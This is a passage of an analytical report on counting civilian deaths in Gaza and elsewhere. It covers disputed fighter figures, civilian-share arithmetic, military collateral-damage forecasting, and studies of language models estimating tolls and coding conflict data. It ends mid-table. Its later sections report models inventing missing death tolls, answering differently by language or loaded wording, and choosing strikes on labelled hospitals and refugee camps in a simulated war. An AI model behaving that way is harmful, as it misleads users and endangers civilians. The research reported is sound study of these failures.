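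The army's first response did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later the army called them "incorrect" but supplied no others. Its public claims had been much higher and had fluctuated: 13,000 dead fighters in February 2024, 12,000 a week later, 17,000 that August and 14,000 "with high probability" in October. In January 2025 the departing chief of staff put the number at 20,000. According to the magazine's sources, some of these claims probably came from an older tally without names, based largely on field officers' reports. One officer described a battalion in Rafah that recorded about 100 dead Palestinians as "terrorists" although all but two were unarmed.

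A person-by-person list deserves more trust than that as a count of identified fighters, though it is bound to miss some fighters. ACLED's *After a year of war, Hamas is militarily weakened* (2024) found a similar gap. Israel claimed to have killed 17,000 fighters, but army reports that gave a time, place or operation accounted for only about 8,500. This is weak confirmation because both low figures come from the Israeli army.

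### Fifteen in every sixteen

A month after the database story, The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reported an even higher civilian share for the period beginning 18 March 2025, when Israel ended a ceasefire. It attributed the ratio to data from ACLED, the conflict monitor, but the ratio does not appear in ACLED's *Gaza after two years* (2025). The newspaper compared ACLED's figure of about 1,100 dead fighters with more than 16,000 deaths in statistics the UN had published. Using exactly 16,000 deaths gives a civilian share of 93 per cent, or about 14 in 15.

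ACLED's figures give a lower share, roughly 83 per cent, with about 10,000 civilians among more than 12,000 dead. The difference arises partly because the newspaper's calculation counts everyone except the 1,100 dead fighters as a civilian. The 1,100 is low by design because it comes from detailed army reports. ACLED's *Coding of fatalities in Gaza since 7 October 2023* (2023) explains that its staff ignore broad claims they cannot tie to particular events. Israel claimed 2,100 dead fighters for the period up to August, which would lower the civilian share from 93 per cent to 87. So 15 in 16 is best read as a maximum for those months, although the share is very high even on Israel's figure.

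The share changed again after the ceasefire of October 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* reported in July 2026 that about 420 of some 1,000 dead were fighters, and inferred that fewer than half of the people Israel had killed were civilians. But 420 is 42 per cent of 1,000, so the inference holds only if Hamas killed at least 160 of the 1,000. The newspaper says Hamas killed "dozens" or more.

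The mix of ages and sexes among the dead also changed. Women and children were 35 of the 152 people killed in July 2026, or 23 per cent, according to figures in the Hebrew report *18 הרוגים ביממה* (Tahel, 2026). A single percentage for the whole war does not show these differences.

### One set of deaths, several shares

Data from the Gaza Mortality Survey can be used to compare different rules for estimating the civilian share on the same set of deaths. Spagat and colleagues estimated that women, children and people over 64 made up 56.2 per cent of the 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025, with an interval from 50.4 to 61.9 per cent. The other 32,900 were men aged 18 to 64.

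Comparing the dead men with women of the same ages, 16,600 of whom died violently, gives a rough estimate of how many of the men were fighters. If Gaza had equal numbers of men and women, and civilian men ran the same risk as women, about 16,600 of the dead men were civilians and 16,300 were fighters. Sampling error alone could change the estimate of fighters by nearly 7,000 in either direction.

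| Whom the rule counts as fighters | Fighters | Civilian share of the survey's 75,200 | Civilian share of the ministry's 49,090 | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every man aged 18 to 64 | 32,900 in the survey | 56% | 54% | Minimum, if hardly anyone else fought |
| Everyone in the army's public claim of January 2025 | 20,000 | 73% | 59% | Estimate that outsiders cannot check |
| Men in excess of the number of women | 16,300 | 78% | – | Estimate that depends on equal risk |
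| Everyone listed as dead by May 2025 | 8,900 | 88% | 82% | Maximum for that total, if everyone listed was a fighter |

The equal-risk assumption is the main weakness of the 78 per cent estimate. Men in Gaza took greater risks to fetch food and firewood, according to JFJFP's opinion article *The IDF admits killing 70,000 Palestinians in Gaza*. If so, more of the dead men were civilians than estimated, and the civilian share is above 78 per cent. The share would be lower if many women or teenage boys fought.

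Even the minimum estimate of the civilian share depends on the age at which childhood is taken to end. In the survey's raw sample, before weighting, women, children and older people were 52 per cent of the violent deaths. Moving the 31 boys aged 12 to 17 into the "fighting age" group would reduce that to 44 per cent. Spagat and colleagues calculate that even if all 12,200 missing people were dead, most of them men, the 56.2 per cent estimate would fall only to 52.2 per cent.

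### The critics' case against the ministry's data

The total is no longer the main point of dispute. Israeli media reported in January 2026 that the military accepted a toll of about 70,000, according to Reuters (2026), though a military spokesman denied this (The New Arab, *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*, 2026). Aizenberg (2026) criticizes the ministry's figures at length in *Everything You Need to Know About Gaza’s Fatality Numbers*, but he also finds a total of 71,800 plausible as a count of deaths from all causes. He objects to what people infer from it.

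Aizenberg estimates that 25,000 fighters died and regards the 8,900 as only those whom the army could match by full name to a pre-war list. He estimates that the toll also includes over 10,000 natural deaths and thousands of people killed by Hamas through misfired rockets, executions and clashes with clans. For the natural deaths, he cites a ministry official who admitted in April 2025, after the ministry had removed several thousand names, that many of those people had died naturally. As a precedent for undercounting fighters, he cites the war of 2008–09, after which Hamas first admitted losing 48 fighters and later 600 to 700, which matched Israel's estimate.

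The precedent is a good reason to distrust what Hamas says about its own losses. It is a weaker reason to distrust the ministry's list, which does not distinguish fighters from civilians and whose proportion of women, children and older people closely matches the survey's.

Most of the evidence on natural deaths contradicts Aizenberg. The MSF staff survey found no sign that natural deaths inflated the ministry's list, and the Gaza Mortality Survey found more violent deaths than the ministry had. In September 2026 the ministry reported 24,650 deaths from all causes in 2025 and attributed 70.1 per cent to direct Israeli attacks (Aksoy 2026, *Gazze'de geçen yıl hayatını kaybeden 25 bine yakın Filistinlinin yüzde 70'i*). The ministry therefore now distinguishes causes of death, though its early lists evidently contained errors. ACLED had recorded about 400 deaths from internal Palestinian violence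 by September 2025, not counting deaths from misfired rockets.

Even if Aizenberg is right on every point, which is the critics' strongest case, most of the dead would still be civilians. Subtracting 10,000 natural deaths and, say, 3,000 killings by Hamas from 71,800 leaves 58,800. Subtracting 25,000 fighters leaves 33,800 civilians, or 57 per cent of the remaining deaths.

It also implies that oddly few of the men killed were civilians. If men aged 18 to 64 made up the same proportion of these deaths as in the survey, about 25,700 of them died, and only about 700 were civilians, compared with some 13,000 women of the same ages. The real gap between civilian men and women would be smaller, because his 25,000 includes fighters who died inside Israel on 7 October 2023, and because 73.4 per cent of those who died in 2025 were male. But bombs that killed so many women at home must have killed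 many civilian men beside them. The civilian share is much more likely to be well above 57 per cent, though the evidence does not justify a precise figure.

### What a civilian share implies about lawfulness

No treaty sets a lawful civilian share of the dead. Proportionality applies to each attack and depends on what the commander expected beforehand, while the civilian share describes the combined outcome of thousands of attacks.

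Two armies that each kill 100 fighters and 100 civilians in 100 attacks have the same civilian share of the dead, 50 per cent, but their attacks can be very different. One army might kill one fighter and one civilian in every attack. The other might kill one fighter and no civilians in each of its first 99 attacks, then destroy an apartment block to kill one more fighter, killing 100 civilians as well. That last attack looks very hard to justify.

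The share can also mislead about whether a single attack was lawful. If an attack on a missile depot at night kills two civilian watchmen and no fighters, the share is 100 per cent, but the attack may well be lawful. Shooting 20 fighters who have surrendered is a war crime, though the share is zero. The share leaves out wounded civilians, ruined homes and military advantage, all of which count under the rule of proportionality. An army can also lower its share by killing more fighters, without killing fewer civilians.

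An adviser can still learn something from a high civilian share. Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala programme told +972 Magazine that 83 per cent would be unusually high for a whole war, and that since 1989 only Srebrenica, Rwanda and the siege of Mariupol had exceeded it in her programme's data. The comparison is loose, because the 83 per cent includes every unidentified man as a civilian and other datasets may not. Even so, if a commander approved attacks based on forecasts of one civilian killed per fighter and the records suggest three or four, the forecasts were wrong, the attacks departed from the plans, or someone labelled the dead by a different rule. To find out which, the adviser needs the file on each attack, showing whom the staff expected to find there, what they hoped to gain, and how they classified the men they could not name.

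## Forecasting civilian deaths before an attack

Before many air strikes, staff estimate how many civilians the attack will harm. Their forecast helps a commander apply the rule of proportionality, and in some armies it determines who may approve the attack. Both uses depend on whom the staff count, and lawyers disagree about whether to count several groups who are often near military targets.

### How staff make a forecast

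A detailed public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an American instruction that the Pentagon has since replaced with a classified version. Staff begin by marking a hazard area around the target, whose size depends on the weapon and how far it may miss. If the area contains no homes, schools or other protected sites, the estimate is "low" and they can stop. Otherwise they look for a smaller bomb, a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground, or a different aiming point. If people are still at risk, they estimate the number of casualties, in essence like this:

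casualties = people per unit of area × area affected × casualty factor

Population density comes from tables for different kinds of building, by day and by night. The casualty factor, either 1 or 0.25, is the share of people in the affected area whom the weapon is likely to harm. Suppose a block of flats has 4 people per 1,000 square feet at night and the attack affects 10,000 square feet. That puts 40 people at risk, and a factor of 0.25 gives a forecast of 10 casualties. Casualties include the injured, so deaths may be far fewer.

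The method leaves out passers-by whom staff cannot predict, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, which occur when a bomb sets off explosives stored nearby. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul killed more than 100 civilians. The Pentagon concluded that the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State, according to Defense Daily. The general who approved the attack did not know that so many people were inside the building, and the investigating officer said the general would have refused if he had known.

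Old data cause errors too. Under the 2015 instruction, staff had to use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days with a waiver. If the classified version kept that rule, the reported use of seven-year-old images for the attack on the school at Minab would have broken it.

### The cut-off value

The rule of proportionality does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, so commanders must judge each attack on the information reasonably available at the time.

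The non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths (or casualties, in the 2015 instruction) above which a commander needs higher approval. In the hypothetical compound attack, the limit of 14 was a cut-off value. Under the 2015 instruction, an attack expected to exceed the cut-off normally needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President.

The cut-off value is an administrative trigger and doesn't determine whether an attack is lawful. If the limit is 10, destroying a missile launcher that is about to fire on a city may still justify 12 expected civilian deaths, while killing 9 civilians to destroy an empty lorry would plainly be excessive. The French forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), similarly describes its estimation method as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. Governments can also set limits stricter than the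 law requires, for example to satisfy an ally.

American limits on expected civilian deaths grew out of a dispute about who was a civilian. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. A military lawyer stopped the attack because the four people around Omar might be civilians, though Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Central Command then sought limits agreed in advance. With a limit of six expected civilian deaths, the commander could have attacked without anyone deciding whether the four people were civilians.

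Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, reports the further concern that a limit on forecast civilian deaths obscures the duty to reduce civilian harm even when the forecast is below the limit. A limit also applies to each attack separately, so if the limit is five, a thousand attacks could kill 5,000 civilians without any attack needing higher approval.

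### Whom to count

**Human shields** are civilians whose presence hinders an attack on a military target. Some armed groups force or trick people into this position. These involuntary shields have done nothing to lose their protection. One argument for discounting them is that counting them rewards the group for a crime and encourages it to do the same again, but one side's crime does not release the other from its duties. The 2015 instruction counts involuntary shields, along with shields whose motives are unknown.

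The instruction leaves out voluntary shields, treating them as direct participants in hostilities. Supporters of this view say that volunteers accept the danger and deliberately obstruct an attack. Under Melzer's guidance for the Red Cross, people who physically block soldiers may be taking a direct part, but people standing on a bridge cannot physically stop an aircraft from bombing it and only make the attack harder to justify. A later revision of the Pentagon's law of war manual also protects both voluntary and involuntary shields, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields*. Outsiders cannot check whether the classified instruction now does the same.

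Staff often cannot know people's motives. The instruction recommends watching their daily movements, but these may not show whether a family stays in a building out of defiance, from fear or because it has nowhere else to go. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs (2025) accuses Israel of portraying a whole population as human shields or "terrorists" by proximity. Whether or not that charge is fair, an army that presumes people are voluntary human shields can lower its forecasts of civilian deaths without making its attacks safer.

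**Workers in arms factories** are civilians, though the factory is a lawful target. Including them in the forecast seems better than leaving them out, because a commander can weigh only the expected deaths it includes, and can still decide that destroying the factory justifies them. The argument for leaving them out is that they know the risk and take the job anyway, but the rule has no exception for dangerous jobs, and some workers have little choice. The instruction counts civilians inside sites with both military and civilian uses, which does not cover a plant making only shells.

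**Civilians accompanying forces**, such as war correspondents and contractors, raise a similar question. They have chosen to travel with a lawful target, and an army might try to protect its bases by filling them with contractors. But the treaties expressly classify them as civilians. The concern about shielding bases seems exaggerated, because a few contractors will rarely make an attack on a large base excessive, though they could make an attack on a single lorry excessive.

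**Wounded fighters** may not be attacked once they are out of action, but the proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I mentions only civilians. Read literally, it would give no weight to 50 wounded soldiers in a building next to the target. Supporters of the literal reading cite the treaty's wording and argue that wounded soldiers are often so close to their comrades that counting them would hamper ordinary combat. Opponents consider it absurd to protect people from attack and then ignore their deaths. The American instruction classes the wounded as "noncombatants", along with prisoners, medical staff and chaplains.

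**People who die later** from lost water, power or care are the hardest to forecast. Their deaths depend partly on repairs, aid and other attacks, so some lawyers consider them too remote to count. Lattimer reads the test as covering all reasonably foreseeable harm, which would include harm to patients at a clinic known to have six hours of backup power. The instruction calls for casualty estimates if an attack might burst a dam. But it rates an attack "low" if the attack will unavoidably damage a civilian power line and nothing else is at risk, so damage to the line seems to add no casualties to the forecast. Uncertainty about later deaths is a good reason to give a range rather than leave them out, which amounts to forecasting zero.

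### One attack, three forecasts

An army plans to bomb an invented factory that makes both shells and water pumps. To keep the sums simple, everyone harmed dies.

| Expected deaths | Narrow rule | 2015 American instruction | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 residents next door | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 people forced to stay as shields | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 voluntary shields | – | – | 2 |
| 4 factory workers | – | 4 | 4 |
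| 1 contractor repairing army lorries | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 wounded fighters | – | 2 | 2 |
| 3 clinic patients who lose power | – | – | 3 |
| **Total** | **8** | **15** | **20** |

With a limit of 10, the local commander can approve the attack under the narrow rule but must refer it under the other two. With a limit of 15, only the broad rule requires a referral. A government that announces a limit without saying whom it counts therefore reveals little about which attacks a local commander can approve.

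### Limits in the war on Islamic State and in Gaza

For much of the Obama administration, the American limit on expected civilian deaths was zero for most targets in the war on Islamic State, according to Defense Daily. The rules loosened at the end of 2016. Even under the zero limit, commanders could seek approval for attacks they expected to kill civilians. Gersten, by then a deputy commander in the coalition, sometimes asked the head of Central Command, Lloyd Austin, for authority to go up to 15 deaths. He says Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". If so, the limit made a senior officer aware of these attacks but did not stop them.

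The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that the zero limit was far stricter than the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, saw strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. That is plausible, but an army may also raise its limits when fighting reaches crowded cities, so comparing death tolls under different limits cannot isolate the effect of the limits.

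Reported limits in Gaza were much higher. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) quotes an officer who told +972 Magazine that the army could bomb anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform, and kill 20 civilians in the process, "even without special permission". *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites reports that the army raised its limit from one civilian death to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative. These accounts differ on the number of deaths and the rank of the target, so the exact rule is unclear. The Israeli military replies that human analysts make the final decisions and that these decisions comply with the law, but this reply does not rule out a limit of 15 or 20.

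In December 2023, military spokesman Jonathan Conricus called a ratio of two civilians killed for every Hamas fighter "tremendously positive", according to JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025). Such a ratio, like the civilian share of deaths, cannot show whether a particular attack was proportionate.

The bombing of the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 is a better test. Israel was attacking a Hamas commander and tunnels, and the bombs destroyed a whole block, killing or wounding hundreds of civilians. A military spokesperson said the bombs had landed between buildings to destroy the tunnels beneath, and that the collapse of nearby buildings "cannot be avoided". Lattimer answers that the forecast should include foreseeable collapses. That seems right, and the spokesperson's explanation makes it harder to call the deaths unexpected.

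Lattimer concludes that Israel accepted several times more civilian harm than the United States or Britain had in any operation against Islamic State. He infers Israel's forecast of civilian harm from how crowded the camp was and from craters consistent with 2,000-pound bombs. The inference is reasonable, but outsiders would need the actual forecast and the value Israel placed on the target to know how its commanders weighed one against the other.

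### Can software improve the forecast?

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) argues that AI can reduce harm to civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski, who work at the American research organisation CNA, drew on several thousand incidents in which military operations had harmed civilians. They suggest software that warns when people enter the target area, or when new images differ from those used for the forecast. Extra cars outside a house, for example, might indicate a family gathering. Other programs could detect that analysts have begun following the wrong vehicle, or recognise a red cross on a roof.

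The incidents are good evidence of why attacks go wrong, but they do not show that the proposed software would have prevented those incidents. Lewis and Ilachinski call their work a first step. They mention Australian field experiments that showed that recognising protective symbols is useful, but this is a much narrower task than forecasting deaths.

Air & Space Forces Magazine describes software that Palantir has demonstrated. One tool searches for schools, hospitals and homes within a chosen distance of a target. Another can scan photos, reports and social media for signs of civilians, which the user then confirms or rejects. Palantir's engineers say this gives targeting officers better data, but the article includes no error rates or comparison with staff working unaided, so the benefit remains a vendor's claim. Users choose the distance and most of the data sources, and a poor choice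 could make a crowded area look empty.

Dorsey, a law scholar, fears that commanders will rely on numbers in place of judgement. A commander who first sees a forecast of 8 civilian deaths may stay close to that figure even when later information points to 20, an error psychologists call anchoring. Commanders may also trust software too readily and, over time, lose the skill of making the assessment themselves. Dorsey sees the cut-off value as an early example of this reliance on numbers and expects AI to extend it by producing more forecasts, faster.

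Dorsey supports this argument with earlier research on such biases, conversations with senior military lawyers and reports from Gaza, but not with a test of how commanders decide with and without forecasts. Anchoring could also protect civilians, since a first estimate of 20 deaths might make a commander hesitate. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without a limit or something like it, nothing forces officers to discuss what civilian harm is acceptable. Dorsey's concern therefore seems to be a stronger reason not to show commanders only a total than a reason not to forecast at all.

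An army could learn more by comparing its forecasts with the results. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst, says the American military does not do this. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it is generally impractical to isolate how much one tool reduces civilian casualties. Lewis disagrees. He wants to know whether predictions match outcomes, which is easier to check because it does not require isolating a tool's effect.

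Comparing forecasts with actual deaths can also mislead when a limit determines which attacks go ahead. Suppose two planned attacks would each kill five civilians, but the forecasts are three and seven. With a limit of five, the local commander carries out only the attack with the forecast of three. The forecasts were right on average, but that attack killed two more civilians than predicted. An army that uses a limit should therefore expect the attacks it approves to kill more civilians than forecast. Investigators must also count deaths by the same rule as the forecasters, or an accurate program may appear to have missed the four factory workers.

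## How language models apply these categories

Armed forces have begun to adopt large language models, general-purpose programs trained on large amounts of text. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project meant to use them to draft operational plans. Anyone can ask such a model how many civilians an attack killed without defining "civilian". The answer can depend on the language of the question, the wording of a report or the name of a place.

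### The same air strike in two languages

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, randomly selected 50 Israeli air strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish air strikes on Kurds from the Uppsala programme's data. For each strike, they gave the attacker, date and place to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT, and asked how many people had died. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

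On average, the death tolls were 34 per cent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33 per cent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), a preprint with the same title, put the gap at 27 per cent. The standard error for Hebrew and Arabic is 11 points, so a 95 per cent interval would run from about 12 to 56 per cent. The published formula divides the difference by the average of the two answers. If the Arabic answers averaged 10 deaths, a gap of 34 per cent would mean about 7.1 in Hebrew, which is 29 per cent below the Arabic figure.

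GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when asked in the attacker's language. The reported figures are 50 for Hebrew and 7 for Arabic, and 52 for Turkish and zero for Kurdish. These seem to be percentages, because counting such answers as zero deaths widens the average gap to more than 50 per cent, and 50 answers out of 2,500 would be too few to do that. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes, the model repeatedly reported 13 Turkish soldiers dead in a cave. This event did happen, in 2021, but the dead were captives killed by the PKK, a Kurdish armed group.

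Answers to a more open question, about what had happened in each strike, also differed by language. The Arabic answers mentioned children being killed six times as often as the Hebrew ones, and the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones.

GPT-3.5's tolls were too high in both Arabic and Hebrew, but the Hebrew ones were lower on average and so closer to the Uppsala data. Steinert and Kazenwadel also checked Arabic news reports from the days after the Israeli strikes, and these agreed with the Uppsala data.

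A smaller check with GPT-4, on ten strikes from each conflict, showed the same pattern. Both models are now obsolete, and Steinert and Kazenwadel chose two conflicts in which a language gap was especially likely. The percentages therefore describe how early chatbots behaved and should not be applied to the models of 2026.

### Turning news reports into data

Language models are also used to read news reports and record who did what to whom. People still do most of this work for ACLED, Uppsala and the Global Terrorism Database, while datasets such as GDELT rely mainly on machines, according to *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026).

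Human coders follow a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for difficult cases. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) examines whether language models do the same or fall back on the ordinary sense of a word. For example, one American project counts rallies in support of a politician as protests and another coding scheme excludes them, so a model that uses the ordinary sense of "protest" for both will be wrong for at least one of them. Halterman and Keith found that models small enough to run on a home computer had trouble following codebooks, including one for political violence in Pakistan. Training on examples coded by people improved the models' performance by up to 55 per cent.

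*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on a scheme with 15 categories. Under the scheme's rules, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, carrying it out is a protest, and ending it after negotiations is a concession. Given only the category names, the models scored 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. With definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases, they scored 0.63.

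He and colleagues then reversed the order of the codebook's entries without changing the definitions. This changed the labels of 21 per cent of events, but accuracy stayed at about 62 per cent, so a team that checked only overall accuracy would have missed the change. The researchers didn't give human coders the same test, so it is unclear how much more consistent people would be.

*Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models, mostly the small GPT-4o-mini, with expert coders from the Global Terrorism Database. The experts recorded nine details per event, including the numbers killed and wounded. Without seeing the model's entries, they agreed with them more than 55 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another. Seeing the model's suggestions cut their working time by a quarter.

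When a report lacked a detail, most of the models recognised this only about a quarter of the time and otherwise made something up. If a model invents a death toll, it looks the same in the database as a reported one. ACLED also enters a number when a report mentions deaths without saying how many, but it follows published conventions that users of the data can look up.

The models also had to group the reports that described the same event. The best method reproduced 203 of the experts' 371 groups. If software splits the reports of one bombing into two events, the database will count the dead twice.

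### Violence by states and by rebels

*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) compared models with ACLED's human coders on 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon. Four small general models chose ACLED's category for 62 to 79 per cent of events. Two models that Muki and Owolabi had trained on ACLED's African data did so for 94 to 97 per cent.

Some general models mistook battles for attacks on civilians but seldom did the reverse. Google's Gemma labelled 62 of 339 battles in Cameroon "violence against civilians", but labelled none of the 362 attacks on civilians there a battle. Muki and Owolabi call the first mistake "false illegitimation" because they regard battles as legitimate violence. However, the label "battle" does not establish that the violence was lawful, since soldiers can commit war crimes during a battle. Adding five worked examples to the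 instructions cut Gemma's error rate from 18 to 10 per cent but raised that of another model, OLMo, from 4 to 11 per cent.

In Nigeria, every model was less likely to choose "violence against civilians" for events involving state forces than for those involving non-state actors, by 18 to 36 percentage points. Muki and Owolabi conclude that models excuse states in otherwise identical situations, but the figures compare different events. The 1,000 events were split evenly between state and non-state actors. One of the specially trained models had a gap of about 32 points but disagreed with ACLED on only about 30 events. Even if all 30 disagreements fell in one group of 500, they would explain only 6 points of the gap. The other 26 must come from ACLED's own labels. State forces may have attacked civilians in a smaller share of their events, or the sources may have described them more kindly,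 and the comparison cannot show which.

A fairer test uses only events that ACLED's coders labelled as violence against civilians and measures what share the model labelled the same way. In Nigeria, Mistral's share was 22.5 percentage points lower when state forces were responsible, which is a serious bias. Meta's Llama showed no difference there, and in Cameroon OLMo identified a larger share of state violence than of other violence. Some models do treat states and rebels differently, but the direction depends on the model and the country.

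Muki and Owolabi also changed only the actor's name in a report. In Cameroon, this altered 11 to 13 per cent of the general models' labels, not significantly more than neutral edits did, though with about 45 tests per model they could have missed a moderate effect. A changed label is not always a mistake, because the coding rule may depend on who is fighting. In the Pakistani codebook that Halterman and Keith used, a violent clash between two crowds is a riot, while a crowd fighting the police is a violent political demonstration.

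Loaded words had a clearer effect. Inserting "unprovoked" into Nigerian reports changed 21 per cent of labels and "using excessive force" changed 19 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for neutral edits. "Unprovoked" arguably adds a fact, because it suggests that the victims were not fighting, while "using excessive force" is mostly a judgement. Armed groups and governments could use such phrases to influence an automated count. The specially trained models' labels hardly changed. When the general models changed a label in the Cameroonian tests, their written explanations mentioned the inserted words in only 8 to 18 per cent of cases, so an analyst reading them would usually not find the cause.

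### A simulated war with labelled targets

Drinkall tested whether models would choose to attack civilians at all. In each simulation, one model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or LLaMA 3.1) played all six fictional countries in a 14-day air war that began just after one country had attacked another. Every day, each country could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list that ranged from peace talks to air strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

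The list of 30 actions contained 15 kinds of strike. Five were on military targets, such as airbases and weapons factories. Five were on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, and five were on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps.

| Average per simulation | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Dual-use strikes | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
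| Both together | 20.9 | 18.3 | 15.7 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |

In a simulation, six countries could take up to 252 actions, and a player choosing at random would hit civilian targets about 42 times. All three models hit them far less often. However, the names of the targets made clear which ones were civilian, and the list warned that striking a refugee camp would cause "extensive civilian harm". Strikes on civilian targets also became more common as the war went on, rising from 2.5 per cent of days in the first four days to 25 per cent in the last five. Their frequency did not differ significantly by region.

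The ranking depends heavily on the benchmark's definitions. LLaMA made nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini, the only statistically significant difference in these counts. Drinkall notes that the law has no "dual-use" category. A power station is either a military objective or a civilian object, depending on its use and on what destroying it would achieve. If all the dual-use targets were counted as civilian objects, LLaMA's total would be only a third higher than Gemini's.

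The measure of expected civilian deaths is even less robust. For each kind of civilian or dual-use target, Drinkall averaged the civilian deaths in the three deadliest matching events in the Uppsala data for the past decade. A hospital strike counts as 210 deaths because one of its three events killed 471 people, though the median is 100. A refugee camp strike counts as 86 deaths in the main table but 64 in the appendix. Drinkall assigned no value to military targets, so the measure excludes any civilians working in a weapons factory. LLaMA's strikes on dual-use and civilian targets averaged 28 expected deaths, and Gemini's averaged 18. Drinkall presents these figures as relative indicators, not forecasts.

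The list labels the civilian targets, so the models never had to identify them. The benchmark therefore measures willingness to attack people already labelled as civilians, and a model could get a perfect score and still misclassify the cook in the hypothetical compound. The study had no human comparison, and Drinkall accepts that the models may have been more aggressive because half the options on the list were strikes. The instructions also described the attacking country as ready to escalate, so some of the strikes may reflect a model following the role it was given.

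### Why the answers shift

*Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence about the cause. The researchers asked 27 models, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol, whether buildings in satellite images of disasters were damaged. When every building was intact, the models reported damage 7.4 per cent of the time. Naming the place, such as the port of Beirut, raised this to 12.6 per cent, and adding the date of the disaster raised it to 21.6 per cent. Naming a place with no well-known disaster cut false alarms to 2.5 per cent but made the models miss more of the real damage.

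The effect was larger for disasters that the models had learned more about, and it disappeared in openly available models for recent disasters they did not recognise. What a model has learned about a place can therefore change how it interprets new evidence. Giving only coordinates had little effect in the experiment, so an analyst who types "Mosul" into a request to assess bomb damage might get a different answer from one who gives coordinates instead. The percentages may differ for air strikes, but current models have this weakness too, not just GPT-3.5.

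Steinert and Kazenwadel suspect a related mechanism in their own results, with GPT-3.5 repeating death tolls that were common in its training data, either from more famous attacks or from running totals for a whole war. The inflated tolls and the 13 dead in the cave fit this explanation, but it remains conjecture because nobody traced a particular figure back to the training data.

The mix of sources in each language probably also matters. Steinert and Kazenwadel found a Turkish news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, which would help explain why the model so often denied the strikes in Turkish. The news archive they used did not cover Hebrew or Kurdish, so they could not compare both sides' coverage of either conflict.

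Muki and Owolabi's experiments with inserted phrases show that small models respond to the framing of a report. They did not vary the user's question, so they don't show whether asking "how many terrorists did the strike kill?" leads a model to label more of the dead as terrorists. Models may also lose definitions when they summarise, for instance by turning "120 casualties" into "120 dead". Human journalists make this mistake, and a model could learn it from them, but none of these experiments measured how often models make it.

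### Errors and choices

A better model should less often report the toll of the wrong strike, invent a number that the source lacks, or change a label because someone reordered the codebook. Training on human-coded examples already brought small models' labels close to ACLED's, and it also taught the models to distinguish battles from attacks on civilians as ACLED does.

Answers would still differ even if every fact were right. Suppose a strike on an armed group's office kills five gunmen, two police officers, the group's cook and three passers-by, and cuts the power to a clinic, where a patient dies the next day. A model with a complete and accurate file could count three civilians killed (only the passers-by), four (adding the cook), six (adding the police officers) or seven (adding the patient). Each count follows from a rule that some institution or lawyer defends. A user who receives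 only the number cannot tell which rule the model applied, and two users who word the question differently may get counts based on different rules.

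## Ways to build disagreement into a system

A developer who accepts that informed people define "civilian" differently still has to decide what the software will do. The software can apply one fixed definition, default to the most protective one, or give results under several named definitions. It can also store the facts and classify only when asked, or decline to classify and pass the case to a person.

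### One strike, four totals

In a hypothetical case, an air strike hits the office of an armed group that governs a town. Ten people die: three armed men from the group's fighting wing, two policemen, a paymaster, two women, a boy of 16 who had carried ammunition to a store earlier that week, and a man nobody can identify. The strike also cuts power to a clinic, where a patient dies the next day. The group's membership list includes the armed men, the policemen and the paymaster, but not the boy or the women.

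| Civilian deaths | All males of 16 and over are fighters | Membership test | Function test | Function test, with indirect deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three armed men | – | – | – | – |
| Two policemen | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Paymaster | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Two women | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
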